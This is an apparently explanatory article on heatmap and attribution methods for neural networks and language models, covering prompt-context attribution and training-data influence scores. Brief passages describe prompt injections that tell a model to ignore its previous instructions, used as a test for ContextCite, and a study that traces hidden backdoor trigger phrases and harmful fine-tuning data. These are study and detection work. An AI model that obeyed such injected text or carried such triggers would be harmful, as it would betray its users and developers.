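All three rows satisfy completeness. In the last row, the output at the baseline is already at the cap, so there is no change to divide between the features. If each feature averages 0.5, an analyst who uses the average as the baseline gets a blank map, while one who uses zero gets a map that highlights both features.

In an image, the choice of baseline can reverse which parts are coloured. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient for each pixel by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value, so a pixel that matches the baseline stays blank. In the previous section's example of a black ball on a white background, only the background can be coloured with a black baseline, and only the ball with a white one.

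Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. The baseline must meet both conditions because somebody could alter a picture of a microscope so that its "elephant" score is zero, and traces of that picture would appear in the heatmap if it were the baseline. For photographs they use a black image, though they say random noise would also work. For text they set the numbers that represent each word to zero. No real text corresponds to this input, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small numbers.

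Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For images of handwritten digits, they use black, the background color. For DNA, they use either the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. Shuffling keeps the letters but changes their order, so the scores show what the order contributed.

Another option is to average over many baselines. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes Expected Gradients, which does this for Integrated Gradients. The scores then add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. In the photograph of the ball, a mixture of black and white baselines lets both the ball and the background receive a score. The map then depends less on one arbitrary colour, but the user still has to choose the baselines. For example, the map for a chest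 X-ray can change depending on whether the baselines are X-rays of healthy patients or of all patients at the hospital.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Most of these methods date from 2013 to 2017, and several are still standard. In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues described plain gradients and Integrated Gradients as widely used for image classifiers. They compute Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. Sankaran's April 2026 course teaches gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Its example code uses the software library Captum to compute an Integrated Gradients map in two lines, with 50 points along the path. Guided Backpropagation appears in the course notes only as a method that fails a test.

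Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey treats SHAP, LIME, LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM as main methods alongside Integrated Gradients, though its literature search mostly stops at the end of 2024. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are also used well beyond image research. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists uses in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis, and proves limits on what users can learn from such complete methods. For language models, researchers have added methods that remove parts of the prompt or read the model's attention weights.

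## How can we tell which parts of a prompt a language model used?

A language model predicts its answer one token at a time, whereas an image classifier gives its answer in one step. A 200-token answer takes 200 predictions, and each one after the first depends on the model's earlier output as well as the prompt.

The number that a heatmap explains is usually the probability of the response that the model actually wrote. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of less than one in a billion, which is why most methods work with logarithms. Different sentences of a response also tend to draw on different parts of the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore let the user select one statement and compute

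p(statement | prompt, response so far)

This formula keeps the response text before the statement fixed even when the prompt changes. Suppose a model's first sentence adds up some figures from the prompt and its second sentence uses the total. The total is already in the text, so the second sentence may be just as probable without the figures, in which case its heatmap would not highlight them.

### Attention weights as a heatmap

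Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. A head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each token i a weight αᵢ, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The head's output is

output = sum of αᵢ × vᵢ

where vᵢ, the value vector, is a list of numbers that the head computes from the model's representation of token i.

Attention weights are easy to turn into a heatmap because the model already computes them and they come as one number per token. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls them "a direct indication" of what is most important to the model, but also urges great care in drawing conclusions from them. A model can have more than a thousand heads, so the simplest heatmap averages the weights over all heads and layers.

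However, a token with a large attention weight doesn't necessarily contribute much to the head's output. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.05 adds a vector of length 0.04, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.1. After the first layer, a token's representation also contains information from the tokens before it, so a head that puts its weight on a full stop may be using information from the sentence that the full stop ends.

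### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention on a range of language tasks. They found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based scores for the same words, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. The formula for a head's output shows how this can happen. If "brilliant" and "moving" in a film review have the same value vector, splitting the weight 0.9 to 0.1 between them gives the same output as splitting it 0.1 to 0.9. One heatmap would highlight "brilliant" and the other "moving", but the model's prediction would be the same.

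Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, questioned both arguments. The first assumes that attention must agree with other importance scores to be a valid explanation, but two scores can disagree because they measure different things, as the slopes and contributions did in the Lorenz experiment. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered the second by arguing that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

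They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. A working model computes its weights from the input, so it may never produce the weights a researcher inserts by hand. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed a simple diagnostic network for testing attention weights. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, they found the substitute weights performed less reliably than the learned ones.

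The disagreement is partly about what an explanation has to do. Attention weights accurately record one step in the model's calculation. But people reading a heatmap usually want to know whether the answer would have been different without the coloured words, and the weights alone don't show that. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's view and uses attention to highlight sentences in legal cases, but it still tests the highlighting by removing the sentences with the most attention and checking whether the prediction changes.

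An experiment in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows that average attention can reveal little about whether a model uses an instruction. Researchers told a model not to use a certain word, and it sometimes used the word anyway. In the cases where most failures occurred, the average attention weight on "Do not" was 0.006 whether the model obeyed or not. The weight on the forbidden word was 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't. These figures average over all attention heads, so a few heads may still have behaved differently.

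### Tokens that attract attention whatever they mean

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a great deal of attention although they carry almost no information. In many language models, the first token of the text is a sink, whatever word it is. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also lists separator markers in older language models and patches of background in image models. One definition in the survey counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average by a very large factor, such as 1,000.

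The weight on these tokens seems to have little effect. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that the main sinks in a Llama model have much smaller value vectors than other tokens, so even a large weight adds little to the output. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes switching off single heads in three models and measuring accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam. Switching off a head that put most of its weight on the start-of-text marker consistently had minimal effect.

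A heatmap of raw attention can therefore be brightest on a token that hardly matters, with the rest of the prompt almost blank. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends removing the sinks before further analysis. This was easy in the translation model it studied, where the sinks were always language tags and punctuation. It is harder in models that write long chains of reasoning. In one chain from a DeepSeek model, *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* identifies additional sinks at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. These tokens behaved normally until layer 22, so neither their positions nor the early layers would have revealed them.

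### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, measures what happens when sentences are missing. It is similar to LIME and works in five steps:

1. Split the context, such as a set of news articles, into sentences.
2. Make n shortened versions of the context, keeping or removing each sentence with equal probability.
3. Run the model on each version and record the probability p of the original response. The model doesn't write a new response.
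4. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. Fit a linear function to the log-odds and use its weights as the attribution scores.

Log-odds suit a linear function because they can take any value, while a sum of weights could easily predict a probability above 1. The fit chooses a constant b and weights w that minimise

sum over versions of (log-odds − b − w₁v₁ − … − w_d v_d)² + λ × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

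where d is the number of sentences and vⱼ is 1 if sentence j is present and 0 if it is missing. The last term is a penalty known as LASSO. It pulls the weights towards zero and sets many of them to exactly zero, and the user chooses its strength λ.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite uses only 32 ablations. Without the penalty, 32 measurements couldn't determine 98 weights, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit equally well. The penalty favours solutions in which few sentences matter, which is a good assumption only if the response depends on few sentences, as it did here. The measured log-odds fell into four clusters, according to which of two important sentences were present, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each.

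Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the assumption more widely by counting the sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability at least twofold. They usually found only a few, even in long contexts, for both news summaries and answers to questions. But a sentence with a small effect can get a score of zero, so the model may have used a sentence that a ContextCite heatmap leaves blank.

The random removals also help with redundant evidence. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds of the answer are 4 if at least one is present and −4 if both are missing. ContextCite removes both in about a quarter of its trials, and without the penalty the best fit gives each sentence a weight of 4. The heatmap correctly colours both sentences, but the weights wrongly predict that removing just one would lower the log-odds by 4.

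Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared methods on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. They measured the top-k drop and the LDS on responses from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat average attention, the size of the gradient, removing one sentence at a time, and how similar each sentence was in meaning to the response. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so good results for attention on one model are weak evidence that it will work on another.

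ContextCite fits the effects of ablations directly, so both measures favour it. A test with prompt injections comes closer to having a known right answer. A prompt injection is text hidden in a document to control a model's response, for example by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. When such an attack changed the response, ContextCite gave the hidden text the highest score more than 95% of the time. However, these attacks have strong effects, and a sentence that only slightly shifts an answer is harder to find. Scores are also harder to interpret if the model already knew the content, a problem that *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examines.

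### Learning which attention heads to trust

ContextCite needs new ablations for every response. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) wanted to avoid this by using attention weights, even though results on attention weights had been mixed. They cite Serrano and Smith, who found that attention weights give some indication of the effect of setting a weight to zero, but that gradients predict it better.

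The AT2 method relies on attention heads having different functions. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini is given a report of an American football game and generates a statement that a kicker scored field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. A head in layer 19 gives high weights to exactly these three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 give high weights to words that seem unrelated. Averaging the weights over all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

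AT2 gives every head its own coefficient θ, and scores a piece of text with

score of piece i = sum over heads h of θₕ × (attention of head h to piece i)

The attention to a piece is the total weight on its tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples, then adjusted the coefficients so that the scores best predicted the measured log-odds. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 responses at 32 ablations each. After that, scoring a new response requires no ablations.

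In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets, AT2 beat both average attention and gradients, and did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each response. These results held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was again poor. Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients from the task itself. Scoring a response took less than half as long as a single run of the model.

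The results bear on the 2019 dispute because they show that attention weights do contain enough information to predict what happens when text is removed, although it took ablations to find out which heads provide it. AT2 requires access to the weights inside the model, so it can't be used on the many models that companies offer only through an interface that returns text.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and AT2 can colour this text as well as the prompt. A user can see which written steps influenced the final answer, but not yet which parts of the prompt led to those steps. AT2 performed similarly well on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek.

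### Removing one sentence at a time, but faster

The most direct ablation score is the leave-one-out score, which measures how much the response's log-probability falls when one sentence is removed. It is easy to interpret, but the 98-sentence context would take 99 runs of the model, one with the full context and one with each sentence removed. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to reduce the computation.

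One way to reduce the computation is to reuse earlier work. A transformer's calculations for a token depend only on the text up to that point, so removing a sentence doesn't change the calculations for the text before it, and the software can store and reuse them. In theory this halves the computation, but Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times, with almost no change in the scores.

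Another way is to start with larger pieces. For a document with ten paragraphs, the software can remove each paragraph in turn, keep the two with the highest scores, and then test only their sentences. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between paragraph scores and these sums was 0.97 on questions that draw on several Wikipedia pages.

Using a smaller model to score the sentences saves the most computation. The large model writes the response, and the small one computes how probable that response is with and without each sentence. Scores from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues also used small models to discard unimportant sentences before the large model scored the rest.

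Together, the shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster, so that scoring a response takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to write it. Liu and colleagues judged accuracy by how well the fast scores identified the few sentences with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores. On three question-answering datasets, their methods gave the best available accuracy across a wide range of amounts of computation, and matched ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation. However, ContextCite isn't designed to reproduce leave-one-out scores.

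A heatmap from a smaller model shows which parts of the prompt that model used, and the large model may have used others. Even with a high average correlation between the two, the heatmap could be wrong in the cases that matter most to a user, for example when the large model misread a sentence that the small one read correctly. The shortcuts also share a weakness of leave-one-out scores, which can miss redundant evidence. If a paragraph states a fact twice, testing whole paragraphs first might find it, but removing its sentences one by one would then give both statements a score of zero.

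*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls to a model are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once with a provable guarantee, assuming that the model's behaviour is stable in a certain sense. Removing one part at a time also serves as a reference for other tests. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses it to check a model's answer when researchers ask which part of a prompt affects its output most.

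### Following an answer through its intermediate steps

Leave-one-out and ContextCite hold the earlier part of the response fixed when they compute scores for a single statement, so they can miss evidence the model used in an earlier step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method that addresses this by passing credit back through the text the model has written. CAGE builds a graph with arrows from each piece of text to the later pieces it influenced.

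Suppose a prompt says that Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens. The model writes "Ana starts with 12 pens" and then "She has 7 left". The direct influences might be:

| Earlier text | Influence on "starts with 12 pens" | Influence on "has 7 left" |
|---|---|---|
| "3 boxes of 4 pens" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "gives away 5 pens" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "starts with 12 pens" | – | 0.6 |

A heatmap of direct influences on the final answer would give the boxes 0.1 and the pens that Ana gives away 0.3. The boxes look unimportant because the number 12 is already in the response. CAGE adds the influence that passes through the intermediate step:

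boxes: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64

pens given away: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36

The boxes now rank first. For longer chains of reasoning, the same calculation adds up the influence along every path. If A is the table of direct influences between all pieces, the totals are

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because influence only runs from earlier text to later text. The direct influences can come from any existing method, including attention, gradients and removing sentences. CAGE sets negative influences to zero and scales the others so that the influences on each new piece add up to 1.

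Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up only the direct influences from the prompt. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and five ways of measuring direct influence. They inserted irrelevant sentences between the real ones in arithmetic problems and measured coverage, the proportion of the real sentences that received roughly an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and by at most 134%, from 0.196 to 0.458. Even with that largest gain, more than half of the real sentences received too much or too little credit.

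Coverage assumes that a good heatmap spreads credit about evenly over the sentences a person would need, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, although Walker and Ewetz present the 40% as a gain in faithfulness in their abstract. They also ran a more relevant test. They replaced prompt sentences one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the original response became less probable. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on the arithmetic problems, by 16% on average, and in all 40 comparisons on two other datasets using the two 8-billion-parameter models, by 11% on average. Walker and Ewetz didn't compare CAGE with ContextCite or AT2.

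The graph is a simplified model of how influence spreads, and Walker and Ewetz don't present it as a description of the network's internal calculations. The method sets negative influences to zero, so a sentence that made the answer less likely stays blank. It also scales the influences on every new piece to add up to 1, so all the credit for a statement ends up somewhere in the prompt. A statement that barely depended on the prompt would receive the same total as one that depended on it completely, so the colours show how the credit is divided but not how much the statement depended on the prompt. Walker and Ewetz found that their results became much worse without these two rules.

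### Training a network or a ranking to do the attribution

Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities or attention weights. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make heatmaps for such models by training two separate networks. The first learns to distinguish the model's real pairs of prompt and response from mismatched ones. The second then learns to select prompt sentences that fit a chosen response sentence and leave out those that don't. Training takes 20,000 queries to the model, and later heatmaps take none. A version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt would reach the same total after 20 prompts.

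Rezaee and colleagues tested their method's selections on short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only the selected facts, then only the remaining facts, and measured how strongly each new biography implied the original sentence. The difference was 0.108, compared with −0.244 for random selections and 0.123 for leave-one-out. But when they measured the probability of the original sentence instead, their method scored only 0.124, while looking for matching words scored 0.725. They describe their method as observational rather than causal. It learns which prompts and responses go together, so a coloured sentence may fit the response without having led to it. Its heatmaps are therefore weaker evidence about causes than those from methods that remove sentences and rerun the model.

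Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, published in September, instead train the attribution scores themselves. They mainly rank components inside a model, such as attention heads, rather than passages of a prompt. Each component i has a score Sᵢ, and every training step begins with a random number k of components to keep. The software then computes

share kept of component i = σ(Sᵢ + c)

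where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and c is the constant that makes the shares add up to k. A component with a share of 0.3 keeps 30% of its normal value and takes the other 70% from a run of the model on a contrasting input. The software adjusts the scores to preserve the original output as well as possible. Since k keeps changing, the scores have to give a good selection of every size. The top five components always include the top four, like the nested Russian dolls that the method is named after.

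On a benchmark for finding the internal components responsible for a model's output, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues also made an input heatmap for one photograph of a dog and a cat, divided into 196 patches. The model could name the dog's breed when they kept only the top 2% of the patches, about four, and replaced each of the others with its average colour. Training took about 30 seconds. They treat this only as a check that the method works on image models, because they used a single picture and the test measures the same goal the method trains for. For prompts, they suggest training a network to predict the scores for each new example.

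This kind of ranking finds pieces that are enough to preserve an output, whereas the top-k drop tests whether those pieces are necessary. Pieces can be enough without being necessary when other parts of the prompt provide the same evidence.

Researchers can also trace a response back to the prompt through the model's internal components. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal activity into separate features. The researchers tested the method on a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a user's messages. It had 12 paragraphs, each containing a different instruction. They wrote eight queries, each meant to make one paragraph relevant, and traced the responses back through the features. In every case, the intended paragraph received a larger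 share of the credit than it did with a neutral query. This doesn't establish that the paragraph mattered most, or that the response would have been different without it. Testing that would require deleting the paragraph and running the model again.

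## How are training examples scored, and how accurate are the scores?

A training-data heatmap colours each training example by its influence score, an estimate of how the model's output would change if developers removed the example or gave it more weight.

### Retraining without the example

The ideal way to score a training example is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model once on all the data and once without that example, then comparing the outputs. This is like removing one sentence at a time from a prompt, except that each removal requires training a new model. A complete heatmap for a million training examples would take a million and one training runs.

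Comparing one model trained with an example to one trained without it would reveal little about the example's effect, because even two runs on identical data produce different models. Each run starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. Suppose the loss on a test question varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing one example raises the average loss by 0.0001. Measuring that difference with a standard error of half its size would require training about 80,000 models with the example and 80,000 without it.

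Several studies found that influence estimates that take little compute failed to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) respond that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They expect a low correlation between the estimates and the retraining results when randomness in training changes the output more than removing the example does. They propose comparing the distribution of outputs over many training runs, with and without the example.

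A distribution can change in ways that its average doesn't show. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but sharply increased the variation between runs. A heatmap of average effects would show the second point in a pale colour, even though the model's prediction would depend much more on chance without it.

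### The influence function

The influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without training a new model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning from statistics, where researchers had used it since the 1970s. Its gradients are slopes of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, not its pixels or words. The derivation has six steps:

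1. Training minimises the average loss R(θ) over n examples, where θ stands for all the parameters. At the minimum, the gradient of R is zero, since otherwise a small step could lower the loss further.
2. Give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε × L(z, θ), where L is the loss on one example. At the old parameters, the gradient is now εg instead of zero, where g is the gradient of the loss on z.
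3. The parameters must shift by some amount Δ to make the gradient zero again. The size of the shift depends on the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that shows how fast the slope for each parameter changes as each parameter changes. A small shift Δ changes the gradient by about HΔ.
4. Setting HΔ + εg = 0 gives Δ = −εH⁻¹g, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.
5. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then change by about (1/n) H⁻¹g.
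6. Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the effect on that example:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × g_test · H⁻¹g

The Hessian measures how sharply the training loss curves around the trained parameters. If the loss curves steeply in some direction, even a small shift that way would noticeably raise the loss on the other examples, so removing z moves the parameters very little in that direction.

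A positive result means the test loss would rise without z, so z helped. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* also gives the effect of adding weight to z, which is negative for a helpful example. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. A reader therefore has to check the legend to know whether red examples supported or opposed an answer.

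A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so it is too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang approximated H⁻¹g_test without forming the full matrix, by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. They do this once per test example, and scoring each training example then takes one gradient and one dot product.

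"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compared the estimated effects of removing training examples with the effects of actually removing them. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 7,840 parameters, the two matched closely for the 500 most influential examples. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. However, after each removal, training continued from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of restarting from random ones, which avoids much of the noise that comes from retraining from scratch.

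Influence also differed from similarity. One of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish was a photo of a dog. In a classifier that told 1s from 7s, some training images of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7. Anyone who judged such a heatmap by whether the bright examples resembled the test image would reject correct scores.

### Why influence functions understate removals

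A model with one parameter shows where the estimate goes wrong. It predicts a single number θ, and its training data are 1, 2 and 6. If the loss on an example z is (θ − z)²/2, training sets θ to the mean, 3. Retraining without the 6 gives 1.5, so the actual change in the prediction is −1.5.

For the influence estimate, the gradient of the loss on the 6 is θ − z = 3 − 6 = −3. The second derivative of every example's loss is 1, so the Hessian of the average loss is also 1. The estimated change is

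(1/3) × (1/1) × (−3) = −1

which is only two-thirds of the real change. To see why, let the 6 have any weight w between 0 and 1. The prediction is then

θ(w) = (1 + 2 + 6w) / (2 + w)

The slope of this function is 1 at w = 1 and 2.25 at w = 0. The influence function uses the slope at w = 1 as if it were constant down to w = 0. But the slope increases as the 6 loses weight, because when the data has less total weight, the same change in weight moves the prediction more. In the derivation, the error comes from using a Hessian that still includes the example being removed.

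*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this by calculating each example's score with the Hessian of the remaining data. If the losses are summed rather than averaged, the Hessian is 3 with the 6 and 2 without it. The ordinary estimate is −3/3 = −1, and the rescaled one is −3/2 = −1.5, which is exact here because the loss is quadratic. In linear and logistic regression, the correction only multiplies the ordinary score by 1/(1 − h), where h measures how much of the curvature comes from that example. Here h is 1/3, so the factor is 1.5. The factor is always above 1, so the ordinary score is always smaller in magnitude than the rescaled one.

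| Removed | Actual change | Influence estimate | Rescaled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +0.67 | +1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.33 | +0.5 |
| 6 | −1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 2 and 6 | −2 | −0.67 | −1 |

The ordinary scores for single examples are all too small by the same proportion, so a heatmap scaled to its brightest example would look exactly right. Researchers had often found influence scores that were too small but in roughly the right order. Rubinstein and Hopkins explain that this happens when most examples need a similar correction.

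Both estimates are wrong for the pair because they add up the effects of single removals. Removing both the 2 and the 6 leaves only the 1 to hold the prediction in place, and neither score accounts for this. Rescaled scores are more accurate for groups when the examples affect mostly different combinations of parameters, which is more likely in a model with many parameters.

The correction matters when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more, because one example may then supply much of the curvature in some direction. With a million examples and one parameter, it would be negligible. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. The rescaled scores predicted the effects of retraining well, while the ordinary scores usually underestimated them. On photographs of cats and dogs, the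 ordinary scores also ranked the removals in the wrong order. All the models were logistic regressions, so the results don't show how well rescaling works when a whole deep network is trained.

### Gradients, subsets and compressed gradients

The simplest alternative leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients, g_test · g. Gradient similarity often divides this product by the lengths of both gradients so that examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate the ranking. Leaving out the Hessian can change the sign of a score. In the classifier of 1s and 7s, Koh and Liang found that without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model classify a test image of a 7, including the training images that did harm.

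TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the training run itself. If the learning rate, or step size, is η, a training step on z moves the parameters by −ηg and therefore changes the test loss by about −η × g_test · g. Adding up these effects gives z credit for the steps that used it:

TracIn score of z = sum over checkpoints of η × (g_test · g)

The checkpoints are copies of the parameters saved during training, which stand in for the full sequence of steps. The score estimates how much training on z lowered the test loss, which can differ from how much worse the model would be without z. Suppose two web pages give the diameter of the moon, and the model is trained on one much earlier than the other. The earlier page may score much higher, although the model would have learned the figure from the other page without it.

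Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, applies Shapley values to training examples. It averages how much an example improves the model when added to different subsets of the data. If either of the moon pages is enough for the model to learn the figure, each gets half the credit, whereas leave-one-out retraining would give both zero. But the exact calculation requires training a new model on every subset, which is impractical for large models.

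Datamodels also use random subsets of the training data. Researchers train a model on each subset, record its output on one test example, and fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which training examples were present. The regression's weights estimate each example's average effect over many subsets and training runs, so they describe the training procedure more than any one model. ContextCite fits the same kind of regression to sentences in a prompt.

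TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, approximates a datamodel from a small number of trained models. It treats each network's output as linear in its parameters near their trained values. It compresses the long gradients with random projections, which roughly preserve the dot products between them, and averages the scores over the models. According to *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), TRAK needs k × (N + n) gradients for k models, N training examples and n test examples.

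### Reaching models with billions of parameters

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own block. EK-FAC builds each block from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block would have a trillion entries, but the two tables have two million in total.

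Calculating gradients for the training text still took a lot of compute. One of their shortcuts was to pick candidate documents by word overlap and calculate gradients only for those. A document may therefore be missing from such a ranking because it had no influence or because the filter dropped it before scoring.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) that splitting the Hessian this way introduces errors that more data can't remove. EK-FAC also covers only certain types of layer, so it leaves out influence through a language model's attention and normalisation layers.

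Their alternative needs no Hessian. The software repeatedly takes a training step, adds random noise to the parameters, and pulls them back towards their trained values. Along the way, it records the loss on each training example and each test example. The influence score is

BIF = −covariance(loss on the training example, loss on the test example)

If the training example's loss and the test loss rise and fall together as the parameters vary, giving the training example more weight should lower the test loss. For the mean of 1, 2 and 6, the method again estimates that removing the 6 changes the prediction by −1, provided the output is the prediction itself and nothing pulls the parameter towards its trained value. The method avoids inverting the Hessian but still measures the effect of a small change in weight.

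Kreer and colleagues tested the scores by retraining a network with about two million parameters on subsets of a standard set of small photographs. Their method matched EK-FAC, and both beat TRAK and gradient similarity. On a language model with 14 million parameters, their method did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling the parameters well. It was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models they compared, but they measured only speed and memory for those models because retraining them would have taken too much compute. The speed comparison used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries. EK-FAC would compare better with more scores to compute, because it does much of its computation once at the start.

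### Do the scores work on language models?

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude that influence functions mostly don't. They fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, by training a small set of added parameters on small datasets. They then compared three gradient-based methods with representation similarity, which measures how similar the model's internal activations are for two texts and doesn't estimate influence. Two of the gradient-based methods, LiSSA and DataInf, approximate the Hessian, and the third leaves it out.

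In one task, the fine-tuning data contained 20 harmful examples among harmless ones. Llama 2 complied with 90% of harmful requests after training on this mixture, compared with 0.5% after training on harmless examples only. A method succeeded on a harmful response if it ranked a harmful training example as the most influential. When half of the data was harmful, the gradient-based methods succeeded 92.5% to 95% of the time on Llama 2. When only 8% was harmful, they succeeded 0.1% to 7.3% of the time, while representation similarity succeeded 97.7% of the time. For a response that gave instructions for insider trading, one method ranked a harmless example about recycling paper first.

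In another task, the model had to name the emotion in a sentence, and the methods had to find training sentences with the same emotion. On Llama 2, the gradient-based methods reached 27% to 33%, and representation similarity reached 88.5%. On simple arithmetic problems, all the methods reached at least 98%. In the final task, the training data contained hidden trigger phrases that switched on harmful behaviour. On Llama 2, the gradient-based methods found examples with the right trigger more than 70% of the time when there was one trigger, but less than half the time when there were five.

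These tests assume that the most influential examples belong to the same category as the test example, which favours methods based on similarity. The photograph of a dog that helped a model classify a fish would count as an error. There is stronger evidence that the harmful examples mattered as a group, since the models behaved safely without any of them. But removing just one might have little effect if 19 others taught the same behaviour, so a low score could be correct about that one removal and still mislead a developer looking for the cause. On Mistral, with 8% harmful data, representation similarity ranked a harmful example first 96% of the time, but only 16% of the harmful examples were among its top 20.

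Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest three causes for the poor results:

- **Approximation.** When software adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it invertible, the inverse can end up close to 1/λ times the identity matrix. The Hessian then has almost no effect on the ranking. This fits the results, where LiSSA and the version without a Hessian often scored almost the same.
- **Convergence.** The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, but it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has done so. The accuracy of the gradient-based methods fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next.
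- **Parameters and behaviour.** Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, yet only the harmful data made the model unsafe.

The evidence for the last cause is weak. An influence score for a test loss depends on both how far and in which direction the parameters move, and two shifts of equal length can have opposite effects on the model's answers.

### How simple baselines compare

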